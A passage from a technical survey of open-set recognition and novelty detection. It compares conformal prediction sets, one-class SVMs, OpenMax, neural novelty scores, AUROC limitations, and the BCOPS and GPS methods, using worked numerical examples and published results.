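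Adding uninformative measurements, for a total of 100 instead of ten, raises the share to about 87%. The same problem affects novel inputs. If class 2 were missing from the training data, the ten-measurement region would still accept 59% of class 2 inputs and label them as class 1.

Hechtlinger and colleagues acknowledge that fitting each class separately discards information about the others. They suggest subtracting a multiple of the other classes' densities from the score,

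f_k(x) − λ Σ_{j≠k} f_j(x),

and on measurements of iris flowers this gave boundaries close to those of ordinary classifiers while still leaving distant inputs unlabelled. The correction has a weakness when classes overlap heavily. Far from all the data every density is close to zero, so the score is too. If more than a share α of class k has negative scores, the cutoff will be negative, and the region for class k will then include everything far away.

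### Least ambiguous sets

*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* instead minimizes the average number of labels returned while keeping the required coverage. If the requirement is overall coverage, the best rule keeps every label k whose probability P(k | x) is at least a single threshold t. If each class must meet its own coverage requirement, the rule uses a separate threshold t_k for each class. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, with class k as the null hypothesis and the other known classes together as the alternative.

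The resulting sets were small in the paper's test on 2,007 images of handwritten digits, averaging 1.27 labels at 98% coverage. A classifier that either names one digit or declines to choose averaged 2.09 labels at the same coverage, with declining counted as returning all ten. The sets also showed which digits were easy to confuse. For example, "3" and "5" appeared together in 109 sets.

The rule ranks labels by class probability, so inputs far from the training data usually still get a label. The probabilities of the known classes add up to one, so a set can be empty only if the thresholds add up to more than one. In a test that sorted abalones, a kind of shellfish, into three age groups, the thresholds for 90% coverage of each class were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.22. These add up to 0.65, so every possible input gets at least one label, even if it contains a typing error or the measurements of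 another animal.

Well-separated classes have higher thresholds and can produce empty sets, but mostly for inputs that lie between known classes rather than far from all of them. For three species of iris at 98% coverage, the thresholds were 0.999, 0.585 and 0.660. The inputs that fall below all three are those on which the classifier is undecided. An input far from the training flowers can have a probability close to 1 for one species and so easily exceed that species' threshold. In the digit test, many of the images that initially received empty sets were ambiguous even to people. The paper suggests looking for new classes in clusters of inputs with empty or ambiguous sets. This could find a new class that lies between known ones but would miss one that lies beyond them.

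Class probabilities sometimes detect novelty better than densities do. Guan and Tibshirani trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and tested on 0 to 9. At the same coverage of the known digits, sets based on class probabilities rejected more of the unseen digits than density-level sets did, whichever of two classifiers supplied the probabilities. The features that separated the known digits from one another evidently also helped to separate them from 6, 7, 8 and 9, but this is not guaranteed for other data.

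### One-class support vector machines

A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two groups with as wide a margin as possible. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 1999) adapted it to a single group. The user chooses a probability ν, and the method looks for a simple region that a new member of the group falls outside with that probability. The method can therefore draw an acceptance region without estimating the whole density.

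The method first applies a map Φ that sends each input to a point in a space with many more dimensions. It then looks for a plane with the examples x_1, …, x_n on one side and the origin on the other, as far from the origin as possible:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξ_i

subject to ⟨w, Φ(x_i)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every i.

Here w sets the direction of the plane and ρ sets its offset, so the plane lies at a distance ρ/‖w‖ from the origin. The first two terms push the plane away from the origin, which shrinks the accepted region. The slack ξ_i measures how far example i falls short of the plane, and the third term penalises these shortfalls.

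With the usual Gaussian kernel, the solution accepts an input x when

Σ γ_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/(2σ²)) ≥ ρ,

which is a weighted sum of bumps of width σ around the training examples. The weights γ_i add up to one and none can exceed 1/(νn). Every example strictly outside the region has the maximum weight, so at most νn examples can be outside. With 1,000 examples and ν = 0.05, no weight exceeds 0.02, and at most 50 examples are excluded. Examples strictly inside the region have zero weight, which keeps the formula short. At ν = 1, all the weights are equal and the sum is an ordinary kernel density estimate, up to a constant.

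The limit of νn applies to the training examples and doesn't guarantee coverage of new ones. If the bumps are very narrow, the region can shrink to small islands around the training examples and miss most new members of the class. Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015), in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*, found that when they chose ν to match a target of 95% on a mixture of normal distributions, no bump width gave a good approximation to the smallest region with that coverage. A larger ν worked better because more examples shaped the function near the boundary. They therefore trained with a larger ν and reset the offset ρ on held-out data to reach 95%.

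Resetting the offset is nearly the same as split conformal calibration. Fitting one machine per known class and choosing each offset by the conformal rule gives the usual class-conditional guarantee. The bump width must still be chosen, and Thomas and colleagues choose the width that gives the smallest regions at coverages around the target. This requires estimating volumes by random sampling, which they recommend only for up to about ten dimensions. As with density-level sets, uninformative measurements can hide an informative one, because each machine is trained on only one class and a Gaussian kernel treats differences in all measurements alike.

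### The weighting decides what gets rejected

Guan and Tibshirani put these approaches into a common frame. Let μ(x) be a weight that says how costly it is to include a label at x. The problem is then to

minimise ∫ |C(x)| μ(x) dx

subject to coverage of at least 1 − α for every known class, where |C(x)| is the number of labels in the set. The argument about volumes carries over once volume is measured by μ, and the best region for class k contains the inputs where f_k(x)/μ(x) is highest.

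A constant μ gives density-level sets, and one-class support vector machines approximate the same regions. Setting μ equal to the training density f ranks inputs by f_k(x)/f(x), which is proportional to P(k | x), and so gives the least ambiguous sets with class-conditional coverage. The two choices behave very differently on the earlier example with classes centred at 0 and 4, at α = 0.05:

| Weighting μ(x) | Region for the class at 0 | Region for the class at 4 | Set for an input at −10 | Mean labels per known input |
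|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.96 to 1.96 | 2.04 to 5.96 | Empty | 0.971 |
| Training density | Below 1.64 | Above 2.36 | Class at 0 | 0.959 |

When size is weighted by the training density, extending the first region from −1.96 to minus infinity adds only 0.0125 to its size, the share of training data there. The extension covers more of the region's class, so the method can move the right-hand edge away from the other class and keep the same coverage. Under a constant weighting, the same extension makes the region's size infinite.

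If μ were the density of the novel inputs, the integral would be the average number of known labels that a novel input receives. Choosing μ therefore means guessing where novel inputs will appear. Using a constant μ means assuming that they are spread evenly, as described earlier, while using the training density means assuming that they appear in the same places as the known classes.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even with a constant weighting, the accepted set depends on the measurement scale. Suppose the logarithm of a measurement follows N(0,1) in the known class. The 95% density-level set accepts original values from 0.14 to 7.10 if computed from the logarithms, and from 0.03 to 5.19 if computed from the original values. The first set accepts an input of 6 and rejects 0.05, while the second rejects 6 and accepts 0.05,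 although both calculations use the exact density. Working with logarithms is equivalent to choosing μ(x) = 1/x on the original scale.

Le Lan and Dinh also show that, under weak conditions, a reversible change of coordinates can make the density of the known data flat, so a density-level method can't rank inputs. They conclude that density-based detection always relies on assumptions about what counts as an anomaly, and that users should state them. A ratio of two densities stays the same because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. Class probabilities are therefore unaffected, and so are the regions that Guan and Tibshirani obtain by setting μ to the density of the unlabelled test inputs.

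## Novelty scores from neural networks

Most deep open-set recognition systems start with an ordinary classifier trained on the known classes. The network turns an input x into features h(x), and its last layer turns these into logits z_1, …, z_K, one per class. The system then computes a score from the features or the logits. The score should be high for known inputs and low for novel ones. If it falls below a threshold, the system rejects the input; otherwise, it returns the class with the highest logit.

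The threshold can come from known-class data alone. Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, set it at the 5th percentile of the scores of validation recordings from known classes, aiming to reject 5% of known inputs. This is close to split conformal calibration, but it controls only how often the system rejects known inputs, not how often it mislabels the inputs it accepts.

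### Four common scores

- Maximum softmax probability: max_k exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is the classifier's highest class probability.
- Maximum logit: max_k z_k.
- Negative energy: T log Σ_k exp(z_k/T), where the temperature T is usually 1.
- Negative distance in feature space: −min_k ‖h(x) − μ_k‖, where μ_k is the mean feature vector of class k in the training data. Variants use the distance to the nearest training examples, or the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction relative to the spread of the training features.

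Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the logits (10, 2, 0) and (3, −5, −7) both give a top probability of 0.9996, although the first input activates its class much more strongly. Novel images tend to produce features of smaller magnitude, and softmax removes much of that information. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) therefore recommend the maximum logit in *Open-Set Recognition*.

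With T = 1, negative energy exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K, and the gap is largest when all K logits are equal. For the logits (5, 5, −5), the maximum logit is 5, negative energy is 5.69 and the top softmax probability is 0.5. An input that fits two classes therefore scores as slightly more familiar under negative energy than one that fits a single class equally well, but as much less familiar under the top softmax probability.

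A novelty score based on distances between features can use information that the last layer discards when it computes the logits, but the features may already lack whatever distinguishes a new class from the known ones.

### Open-space risk

Scheirer and colleagues gave open-set recognition its first formal definition in 2013. According to *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021), they balanced errors on the training data against the risk of labelling inputs far from any training example. For one known class, let f(x) be 1 where the classifier accepts x and 0 elsewhere. The open-space risk is

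R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

where O is the open space, meaning the region far from the training examples, and S is a large ball that contains both. Training then minimises R_O(f) + λ·R_ε(f), where R_ε is the error on the training data and λ sets its weight.

Their first method extended the support vector machine to accept only inputs between two parallel planes. This region is smaller than everything on one side of a plane, but it is still unbounded. Suppose a class fills a disc of radius 2 in two dimensions and S has radius 100. A strip of width 4 that just contains the disc has an area of about 800 inside S, and 98% of that area is open space.

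Later methods made the score fall with distance from the training data. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes a model that defines the open space as everything more than a distance r from every training example. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) shows more generally that thresholding any non-negative combination of decreasing functions of distance can bring the open-space risk to zero.

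A classifier with zero open-space risk can still make many mistakes. Open-space risk covers only inputs far from the training data, so it excludes errors on a new breed of dog whose photographs resemble those of known breeds. Like density-level sets, it also weights all parts of the space equally, so its value depends on the choice of coordinates.

### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) extended this approach to deep networks. Its method, OpenMax, measures distance between logit vectors rather than between images, and replaces the softmax layer with one that has an output for "unknown".

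1. For each class j, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Compute each of these images' distance from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (20 per class in the experiments). This family of distributions comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest and smallest values in a sample. The fitted function F_j(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_j)/λ_j)^κ_j) estimates the probability that an input at distance d is an outlier for class j.
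3. For a new image, take the m classes with the highest logits (m = 10 in the experiments). Multiply the logit of the class ranked i by w_i = 1 − ((m − i)/m)·F(d_i), where d_i is the image's distance from that class's average and F is that class's fitted function.
4. Add up the amounts removed from the logits, Σ z_i(1 − w_i), and use the total as the logit of the unknown class.
5. Apply softmax to all K + 1 logits. Reject the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

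The printed algorithm has exp(−…) where it should have F, which would penalise images for being close to a class. The version given here follows the paper's text.

Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives one class a logit of 12 and every other class 0, so the top softmax probability is 0.994. If F = 0.5 for the top class, OpenMax lowers its logit to 6.6 and gives "unknown" a logit of 5.4. The class still ranks first, but its probability falls to 0.38. If F = 0.8, the logits become 3.36 and 8.64, and "unknown" ranks first with a probability of 0.85.

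In this example, "unknown" gets a higher probability than the class when F exceeds 0.56. If the class has 1,000 correctly classified training images, the 20 largest distances are the outermost 2%, so roughly 1% of those images lie beyond this point. New members of a class often lie farther out than the training images, so OpenMax may reject more than 1% of them. Calibrating on held-out images would avoid this.

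Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with AlexNet, an early deep network, on 50,000 images from 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from 360 other classes and 15,000 "fooling images", which are artificial patterns that networks label with high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than the best softmax threshold did, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It did especially well on the fooling images, which made up half of the images it should have rejected. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that it will probably not reject fine-grained variants of known classes.

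Later comparisons give little reason to prefer OpenMax. *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) removed the class averages and distances, fitted the Weibull model directly to the logits and got better results than OpenMax. *Subject-Level Unknown-Identity Identification from Leap Motion Controller 2 Hand Landmarks* (Moharrer, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition of 21 people by hand geometry, leaving out each person in turn as the stranger. OpenMax separated strangers from enrolled people no better than simply measuring the distance to each person's average.

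An ensemble of decision trees, scored by its highest class probability, did much better in that study. But the models were trained on the enrolled people's samples and then tested on the complete dataset, so the known test samples apparently included training samples. This favours methods that can nearly memorise their training data, as tree ensembles can.

### What AUROC leaves open

Researchers usually compare novelty scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUROC is the AUC introduced earlier, the chance that a random novel input scores as more unusual than a random known one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

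Two detectors with the same high AUROC can have very different detection rates at the same false alarm rate. Suppose one detector ranks 80% of novel inputs as more unusual than every known input and cannot distinguish the other 20% from known inputs. Its AUROC is 90%, and at a 5% false alarm rate it detects 81% of novel inputs. A second detector ranks 10% of known inputs as more unusual than every novel input, and the other 90% as less unusual than every novel input. Its AUROC is also 90%, but at a 5% false alarm rate it detects no novel inputs.

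Two scores with similar AUROCs can detect very different shares of novel inputs at the thresholds used in practice. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares scores for a network trained on ImageNet, using wildlife photographs from iNaturalist as the novel inputs. The softmax score had an AUROC of 88.6% and the energy score 87.2%. With each threshold set to keep 95% of known images, the softmax score detected 59% of the novel images and the energy score 35%.

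The ranking of methods can reverse. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, report the following results for photographs of 100 known and 100 novel bird species. ViM combines logits with a measure of how far the features deviate from the directions in which known features vary. EGUR-A is the paper's own method.

| Method | AUROC | Novel images detected at 5% false alarms |
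|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.2% | 17.6% |
| ViM | 82.6% | 38.5% |
| EGUR-A | 80.6% | 50.9% |

AUROC also does not measure coverage. It is the same whatever the threshold, and it ignores the labels that accepted inputs receive, so a network that often confuses its known classes could still reach 100%. *OpenAUC* (2022) points out that a classifier that never rejects anything can do well on two alternatives, the open-set F-score and normalised accuracy. A more informative curve plots the share of known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly against the share of novel inputs that it accepts.

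### Better classifiers and better detection

Vaze and colleagues asked whether specialised open-set methods were needed. They trained a small network on some classes of standard image collections, held out the other classes as novel, and compared the softmax score with two versions of a leading specialised method. Across methods and datasets, accuracy on the known classes correlated with AUROC at 0.95.

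They then improved the plain classifier with longer training, stronger image augmentation and label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 novel classes, the AUROC of the softmax score rose from 57.7% to 82.7%, and the maximum logit reached 83.0%. With the same training improvements, the specialised method reached 82.5%. The difference between the specialised method and the maximum logit almost disappeared when averaged over six benchmarks. Much of the reported progress in open-set methods could therefore have come from better training of the underlying classifier.

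On ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues compared networks of many designs, using 1,000 novel classes distant from the known ones and 1,000 similar to them. The correlation between accuracy on known classes and detection of novel ones was 0.63 for the distant classes and 0.88 for the similar ones, and it was almost perfect within the ResNet family. A vision transformer departed from the trend, but it had seen images of the "novel" classes earlier in training.

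Their explanation is that more accurate networks should be better calibrated, which makes low confidence a better sign of a new class. But calibration only concerns inputs from known classes. A network that is right on 70% of the known inputs to which it gives 70% confidence can still have any level of confidence on an input whose class is missing from the training data.

The trend weakens among strong classifiers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways, averaging AUROC over 21 detectors and eight collections of novel images. Among networks with accuracy up to the standard network's 76.2%, AUROC rose with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Among more accurate networks, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08.

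Vaze and colleagues mostly compared poorly trained networks with well-trained ones, or networks of different designs and sizes. Krumpl and colleagues changed only the training method, and most of their low-accuracy networks had been trained to resist deliberately altered images (adversarial training). They found that some techniques for raising accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, narrow the range of maximum logits, so the scores of known and novel inputs overlap more. Improving a weak classifier is therefore a sensible first step, but a small gain in the accuracy of a strong one may not improve detection.

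Some systems update the network on incoming test data to improve accuracy, for example when a camera starts to produce blurred images. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) tested four such methods on corrupted images. The methods did not easily combine accuracy on known classes with detection of new ones, and they only partly excluded novel inputs from their updates.

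### Novel inputs close to a known class

An average over all novel inputs can hide errors on the ones most likely to cause harm. Chen and colleagues measure how often a system accepts novel inputs to which its classifier gives at least 90% confidence. Their main classifier is a single linear layer on top of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. With the softmax score at its default threshold, the system accepted 16% of all novel images in the bird photographs and 44% of those given at least 90% confidence. These figures imply that about 37% of the novel birds received at least 90% confidence.

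On photographs of aircraft, with 50 known and 50 novel types, the share of confident novel images that the system accepted rose from 48% to 87% when DINOv2 replaced an older ResNet-50 encoder. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger encoders can make the problem worse, but the comparison doesn't hold the false alarm rate fixed. The older system was also barely usable, because it accepted and correctly labelled only 10% of known aircraft, compared with 50% with DINOv2.

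The set of images that a network is confident about also changes with the encoder. Suppose that, out of 1,000 novel images, a weak network is confident about 400 and accepts 200 of them, while a strong one is confident about 100 and accepts 87. The accepted share rises from 50% to 87%, even though the number of confident errors falls by more than half. The aircraft result is therefore good evidence that confident errors persist with better features, but weaker evidence that better features create more of them.

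A strong general encoder may also make a mediocre classifier for a particular task. The DINOv2 system labeled only about three-quarters of the known aircraft correctly, and its maximum logit had an AUROC of 56.5%. On the same division of aircraft types, Vaze and colleagues trained a whole ResNet-50 and reached an AUROC of 90.7% on the easier novel types and 82.3% on the harder ones. This fits their claim that accuracy on the task helps detection.

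Even good classifiers have more trouble detecting novel classes that resemble known ones. On ImageNet, the maximum logit of Vaze and colleagues' ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 78.7% for distant novel classes and 72.8% for similar ones. If the scores for known and novel inputs were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 72.8% would correspond to detecting 22% of novel inputs at a 5% false alarm rate. The number of novel classes mattered much less. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by about 0.6 points.

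Chen and colleagues' results for a simple distance to class averages, computed from DINOv2 features, show how much detection can vary at similar false alarm rates:

| Images | Known images rejected | Novel images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 6.8% | 42.1% |
| Aircraft | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| ImageNet, similar novel classes | 5.3% | 71.1% |

For aircraft, the system rejects novel types only slightly more often than known ones. The false alarm rate alone would not reveal this problem.

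EGUR-A tests whether there is enough evidence to accept the image as a member of its predicted class. It checks whether the image is close to that class's training examples, whether it is closer to them than to any other class's, whether its nearest neighbours belong to the class, and whether the class average is clearly the nearest. It then combines the result of the weakest check with a measure of how far the image's features depart from those of known images in general.

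When Chen and colleagues set all methods to reject the same share of known images, EGUR-A accepted the fewest novel images that had been classified with high confidence. On birds it accepted 19.8% of these, compared with 24.6% for ViM and 26.1% for the softmax score. However, all methods rejected 41% of known birds in this test, and 70% of known aircraft and 24% of known ImageNet images in the corresponding tests, far more than the 5% or 10% that a user would normally allow. On aircraft and ImageNet, EGUR-A also accepted slightly more novel images overall than ViM.

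### Supernova spectra and seizure recordings

Sasli and colleagues provide one of the few tests of neural novelty scores and conformal prediction sets on the same scientific data. Their 11 withheld classes supplied 289 novel spectra. They computed 16 scores for each spectrum, grouped them into families and measured detection at a 1% false alarm rate:

| Scores used | AUROC | Novel spectra detected |
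|---|---|---|
| Four based on the classifier's outputs | 71.8% | 7.6% |
| Four based on density | 88.1% | 27.7% |
| Six based on distance | 88.2% | 29.8% |
| All 16, combined by a trained model | 94.7% | 34.3% |
| All 16, after outlier exposure | not given | 82.4% |

Outlier exposure trains the network further on examples of unusual inputs, so that it gives them low confidence and places their features away from every known class. Sasli and colleagues divided the novel spectra into five groups and tested each group with a detector trained on the other four, so the detector had usually seen other spectra of the same class. A class with labelled examples is not novel in the sense used here, so the 82.4% applies to finding rare objects of types that astronomers have already identified. The model that combined the 16 scores also learned from novel spectra. For a class with no examples, the 29.8%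 from the distance scores is a better guide.

Similarity to a known class again made detection hard. Simple averages within each family of scores detected only one of the ten mislabelled calcium-rich transients and only four of 67 novae. Novae are eruptions of cataclysmic variables, a class the network was trained on, so it is debatable whether they should count as a new class.

The prediction sets used one minus the estimated class probability as their score. At α = 0.10, 77.5% of novel spectra received a single label, which was necessarily wrong. Known spectra received a single label 89% of the time, so a one-label set was weak evidence that the object belonged to a known class. At α = 0.05, the sets grew to an average of 1.82 labels for novel spectra and 1.37 for known ones.

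At α = 0.20, 40% of novel spectra received an empty set. This is a much better detection rate, but the method may then leave out the true label for a fifth of known spectra, and some of those sets will be empty too. Among known spectra, the classifier's top class probability was better than the combined novelty score at separating errors from correct labels, with an AUROC of 89.5% compared with 83.0%.

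Results on seizure recordings were weaker still. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues tested seven scores on 15-second recordings of brain activity from 206 people, covering four common seizure types and four rare ones. They trained on three of the common types at a time and treated the fourth and the rare types as novel. On the rare types, AUROC ranged from 55% for the softmax score to 66% for the Mahalanobis distance. On the common type left out of training, no score had an AUROC above 58%.

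The Mahalanobis score's 66% corresponds to poor performance in practice. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the rare-type recordings, the system accepted and correctly labelled only 19% of the known-type recordings. Accuracy on the known types was only 55% to 74%, so these results are consistent with a link between weak classification and weak detection.

Some of the apparent detection of new seizure types may also come from differences between patients. When Bakhtiarvand and colleagues left one common seizure type out of training, the energy score's AUROC was 60% on patients absent from training but 51% on patients whose other seizures the network had seen. A face gallery could have the same problem if the strangers used to test it were all photographed with a different camera.

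### Models that accept any label as text

Vision-language models learn to match images with text, so a user can add a class by typing its name, without labelled examples. An image whose class is not on the list of names still has a best match among them. Some detectors therefore put a threshold on the similarity between image and text, or add unrelated names to the list as decoys.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested whether a model recognises an unusual concept when its name is on the list. They collected 30,752 images for 553 phrases, covering subjects such as recent events, fictional things and culturally specific objects. For each of 37 models, they used 2,000 ordinary images to set a threshold so that at most about 5% of images like these would match any phrase on the list. A model counted as recognising a test image if the image's similarity to the correct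 phrase exceeded that threshold.

Recognition ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% across the models, and from 0.5% to 59.6% on a harder subset of 14,285 images. Newer models were not consistently better. On the harder subset, the average was 48.4% for models released in 2022, 41.1% for 2023 and 52.4% for 2025. Luo and colleagues chose this subset because CLIP, one of the earliest such models, gave a low score to the match between each image and its phrase, and this selection partly accounts for the lower scores of related models.

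These figures measure missed labels, and a model with a high recognition rate could still accept many images of things not on the list. They also show that adding a class's name to the list may not be enough for a model to recognize that class reliably. Even the best model missed a fifth of the images in the full collection at this threshold. A lower threshold would recover some of them, but the model would also accept more images that match nothing on the list.

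## Using unlabelled test data to find new classes

The acceptance regions described so far depend only on training data, so they rely on a guess about where novel inputs lie. Unlabelled test inputs can often provide evidence to replace that guess. Scans, network connections or photographs may accumulate before anyone needs their labels, and if a new class has appeared, they include examples of it. A test batch is a collection of such inputs, drawn from the distribution on which the classifier will be used and available before it makes predictions.

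Methods that use a test batch assume the mixture model introduced earlier,

f_test(x) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x) + π e(x).

Class proportions may change and novel inputs may appear, but the distribution of inputs within each known class, f_k, must stay the same. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) treats two older problems as special cases of this setting. If π, the proportion of novel inputs in the test data, is zero, only the class proportions change, which is called label shift. If there is only one known class, the task becomes positive-unlabelled learning, in which a classifier learns from examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of that class with everything else.

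The training data do not have to reflect how common each class is. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) fixes the number of training examples per class in advance. Its example is a door camera that is trained on authorised staff but also records visitors and intruders. A training set with the same number of photographs of each employee fits this model, even if some employees arrive daily and others once a month.

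### Deriving the BCOPS rule

Let A_k be the acceptance region of class k. It gives a wrong label to every test input that it contains and that does not belong to class k. The share of test inputs affected is

P_test(X ∈ A_k) − w_k · P_k(X ∈ A_k),

where P_test is the probability over all test inputs and P_k the probability over members of class k. The region must contain a share 1 − α of class k, and containing more never reduces the number of wrong labels, so the second term is fixed at w_k(1 − α). The remaining task is to make the region hold as few test inputs as possible, which, as shown earlier, means keeping the inputs where f_k(x)/f_test(x) is highest. This rule requires no knowledge of π, e or the shares w_k, because the batch is a direct sample from f_test.

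Guan and Tibshirani call their method BCOPS, for balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets. It replaces the ratio with

v_k(x) = f_k(x) / (f_k(x) + f_test(x)),

which puts inputs in the same order. If someone mixes equal numbers of class k examples and batch inputs, v_k(x) is the probability that an item at x came from the class k examples. A classifier trained to tell the two groups apart therefore estimates v_k without estimating either density. Unequal group sizes change the probabilities but not their order. Measurements that look the same in both groups, and are independent of the rest, cancel out of the ratio, so they do not hide an informative measurement as they can in a density-level set.

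The earlier example with classes centred at 0 and 4 shows how the batch changes the regions. Suppose a tenth of test inputs are novel and follow N(−10,1), and the known classes share the rest equally. At α = 0.05, the region for the class at 0 runs from about −5.0 to 1.64, and the region for the class at 4 contains everything above 2.36. The method rejects practically all the novel inputs, and almost none of the permitted 5% error for the class at 0 falls on the left-hand side. But the batch may not help with a new class that arrives later. For example, an input at 20 would receive the label of the class at 4, because the batch contains nothing there that would justify a boundary.

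### The algorithm

1. Split the labelled data and the test batch at random into two halves each.
2. For each known class k, train a classifier to separate the class k examples in the first half from the batch inputs in the first half. Train another on the second halves.
3. Use the classifier from the first half to score the batch inputs and class k examples in the second half. Swap the halves and repeat.
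4. For each batch input, rank its score among those of the class k examples in the same half. Include label k unless the score is among the lowest share α.
5. If no label remains, mark the input as novel.

Splitting the batch matters as much as splitting the labelled data, because a flexible classifier can memorise which inputs came from the batch. If it scored those inputs, it would give batch members of class k lower scores than held-out examples of that class, and the method would reject many of those batch members.

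The coverage guarantee uses the ranking argument from split conformal prediction. If a batch input in the second half belongs to class k, the classifier trained on the first half has used neither this input nor the class k examples in the second half. Under the mixture model, the input and these examples are all draws from f_k, so the input's score is equally likely to have any rank among theirs. The prediction set therefore includes k with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the classifier has learned.

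Detection has no such protection. If the classifier's scores are random numbers, the region for class k still includes 95% of class k, but also 95% of all other inputs. The method then detects 5% of novel inputs when there is one known class, and 0.25% when there are two and their scores are independent.

Guan and Tibshirani prove that the average set size approaches the smallest possible as the data grow if the classifier's estimate converges to v_k, the batch grows at least in proportion to the training data, and the ratio is neither too flat nor too steep near the cutoff. They also describe a version without splitting. It fits a new classifier for every combination of test input and class, so 10,000 inputs and ten classes would require 100,000 fits.

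### How BCOPS performs

Guan and Tibshirani first tested BCOPS on simulated inputs with ten measurements. Two known classes differed in the first measurement, and a novel class differed from the first known class only in the second measurement, by three standard deviations. They used 1,000 training examples and a batch of 1,500 inputs, a third of them from the novel class, with α = 0.05. The class-probability ratio in the table is f_k(x)/f(x), where f is the training density.

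| Score | Novel inputs rejected | Known inputs given only the correct label | Coverage, class 1 | Coverage, class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density-level | 46% | 57% | 96% | 97% |
| Class-probability ratio | 20% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

The classes are three standard deviations apart, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma a rule with 95% coverage of class 1 can reject at most 91% of these novel inputs on average. BCOPS came close to that limit, even though its random forest had to learn which of the ten measurements mattered.

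The earlier test with the digits 6 to 9 unseen used MNIST images of handwritten digits, with 10,000 for training and a batch of 10,000. With either a random forest or logistic regression, BCOPS rejected the unseen digits better than class-probability sets and density-level sets did at the same coverage, and the random forest version did best. On the known digits, BCOPS gave slightly more wrong labels than class-probability sets built with the same kind of classifier. This is expected, because BCOPS uses part of each class's allowance to reject the unseen digits.

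BCOPS had its most impressive result on records of network connections. The known classes were normal traffic and two kinds of attack (smurf and neptune), and about 3.5% of the test connections were other kinds of attack. An ordinary random forest classified more than half of these new attacks as normal traffic. At α = 0.0005, BCOPS returned empty sets for 97.3% of them and gave the correct label to 99.94% of connections from the known classes. The paper's text puts the number of test connections at about 180,000, but the counts in its results add up to about 251,000. Those counts imply that BCOPS returned empty sets for 8,581 new attacks and 141 connections from known classes.

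With such a small α, the method can exclude a class only if that class has about 2,000 calibration examples. There were also about 8,800 new attacks, so each classifier had thousands to learn from in its half of the batch. A security team facing the first twenty connections of a new attack would have far fewer examples.

### The Generalized Prediction Set

BCOPS trains a classifier to separate two groups and then uses its output as a score, so the training does not aim directly at small prediction sets. The Generalized Prediction Set (GPS) of Wang and Qiao learns the boundary of each region instead. For class k, it looks for a function f_k(x) = ⟨w_k, Φ(x)⟩ − ρ_k, where Φ is the kind of map used by support vector machines, and accepts x when f_k(x) ≥ 0. In this method f_k stands for that function, not a density. The ideal problem would minimise the share of batch inputs accepted while rejecting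 at most a share α of the class k examples. Counting acceptances and rejections makes this hard to optimise, so GPS replaces the counts with hinge losses:

minimise (1/m) Σ_j [1 + f_k(x_j)]₊ + λ(½‖w_k‖² − ρ_k)

subject to (1/n_k) Σ_i [1 − f_k(x_i)]₊ ≤ α.

Here [u]₊ is u if u is positive and zero otherwise, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first sum runs over m batch inputs, and the second runs over the n_k examples of class k. A rejected example of class k adds more than 1 to the second sum, so the constraint keeps the share of rejected training examples at or below α. The penalty comes from the one-class support vector machine and favours small regions through −ρ_k. Each class has its own optimization problem, so separate computers can solve them in parallel.

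The constraint applies to the examples used for fitting, and the loss may be higher on new members of the class. Wang and Qiao prove that, with probability 1 − ζ, the expected hinge loss on new members exceeds the training loss by at most r/√n_k, where r depends on ζ and on how complex the functions are allowed to be. This bound is too loose to guarantee useful coverage. With a Gaussian kernel and ζ = 0.05, r is at least 20 even for the simplest functions allowed, so r/√n_k is at least 0.9 with 500 examples per class. Reducing it to 0.01 would require more than four million examples per class.

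Wang and Qiao therefore had good reason to apply split conformal calibration to every method in their experiments. One test used handwritten zip code digits, with 0, 6, 8 and 9 as known classes and the other six digits as novel. Another used recordings of five speech sounds, with "sh" as the novel class. Both used α = 0.01, so each known class should have had 99% coverage. The biased support vector machine in the table also learns from the test batch, and it penalises errors on labelled and unlabelled data differently.

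| Method | Novel digits rejected | Digit classes at 99% coverage | Novel sounds rejected | Sound classes at 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
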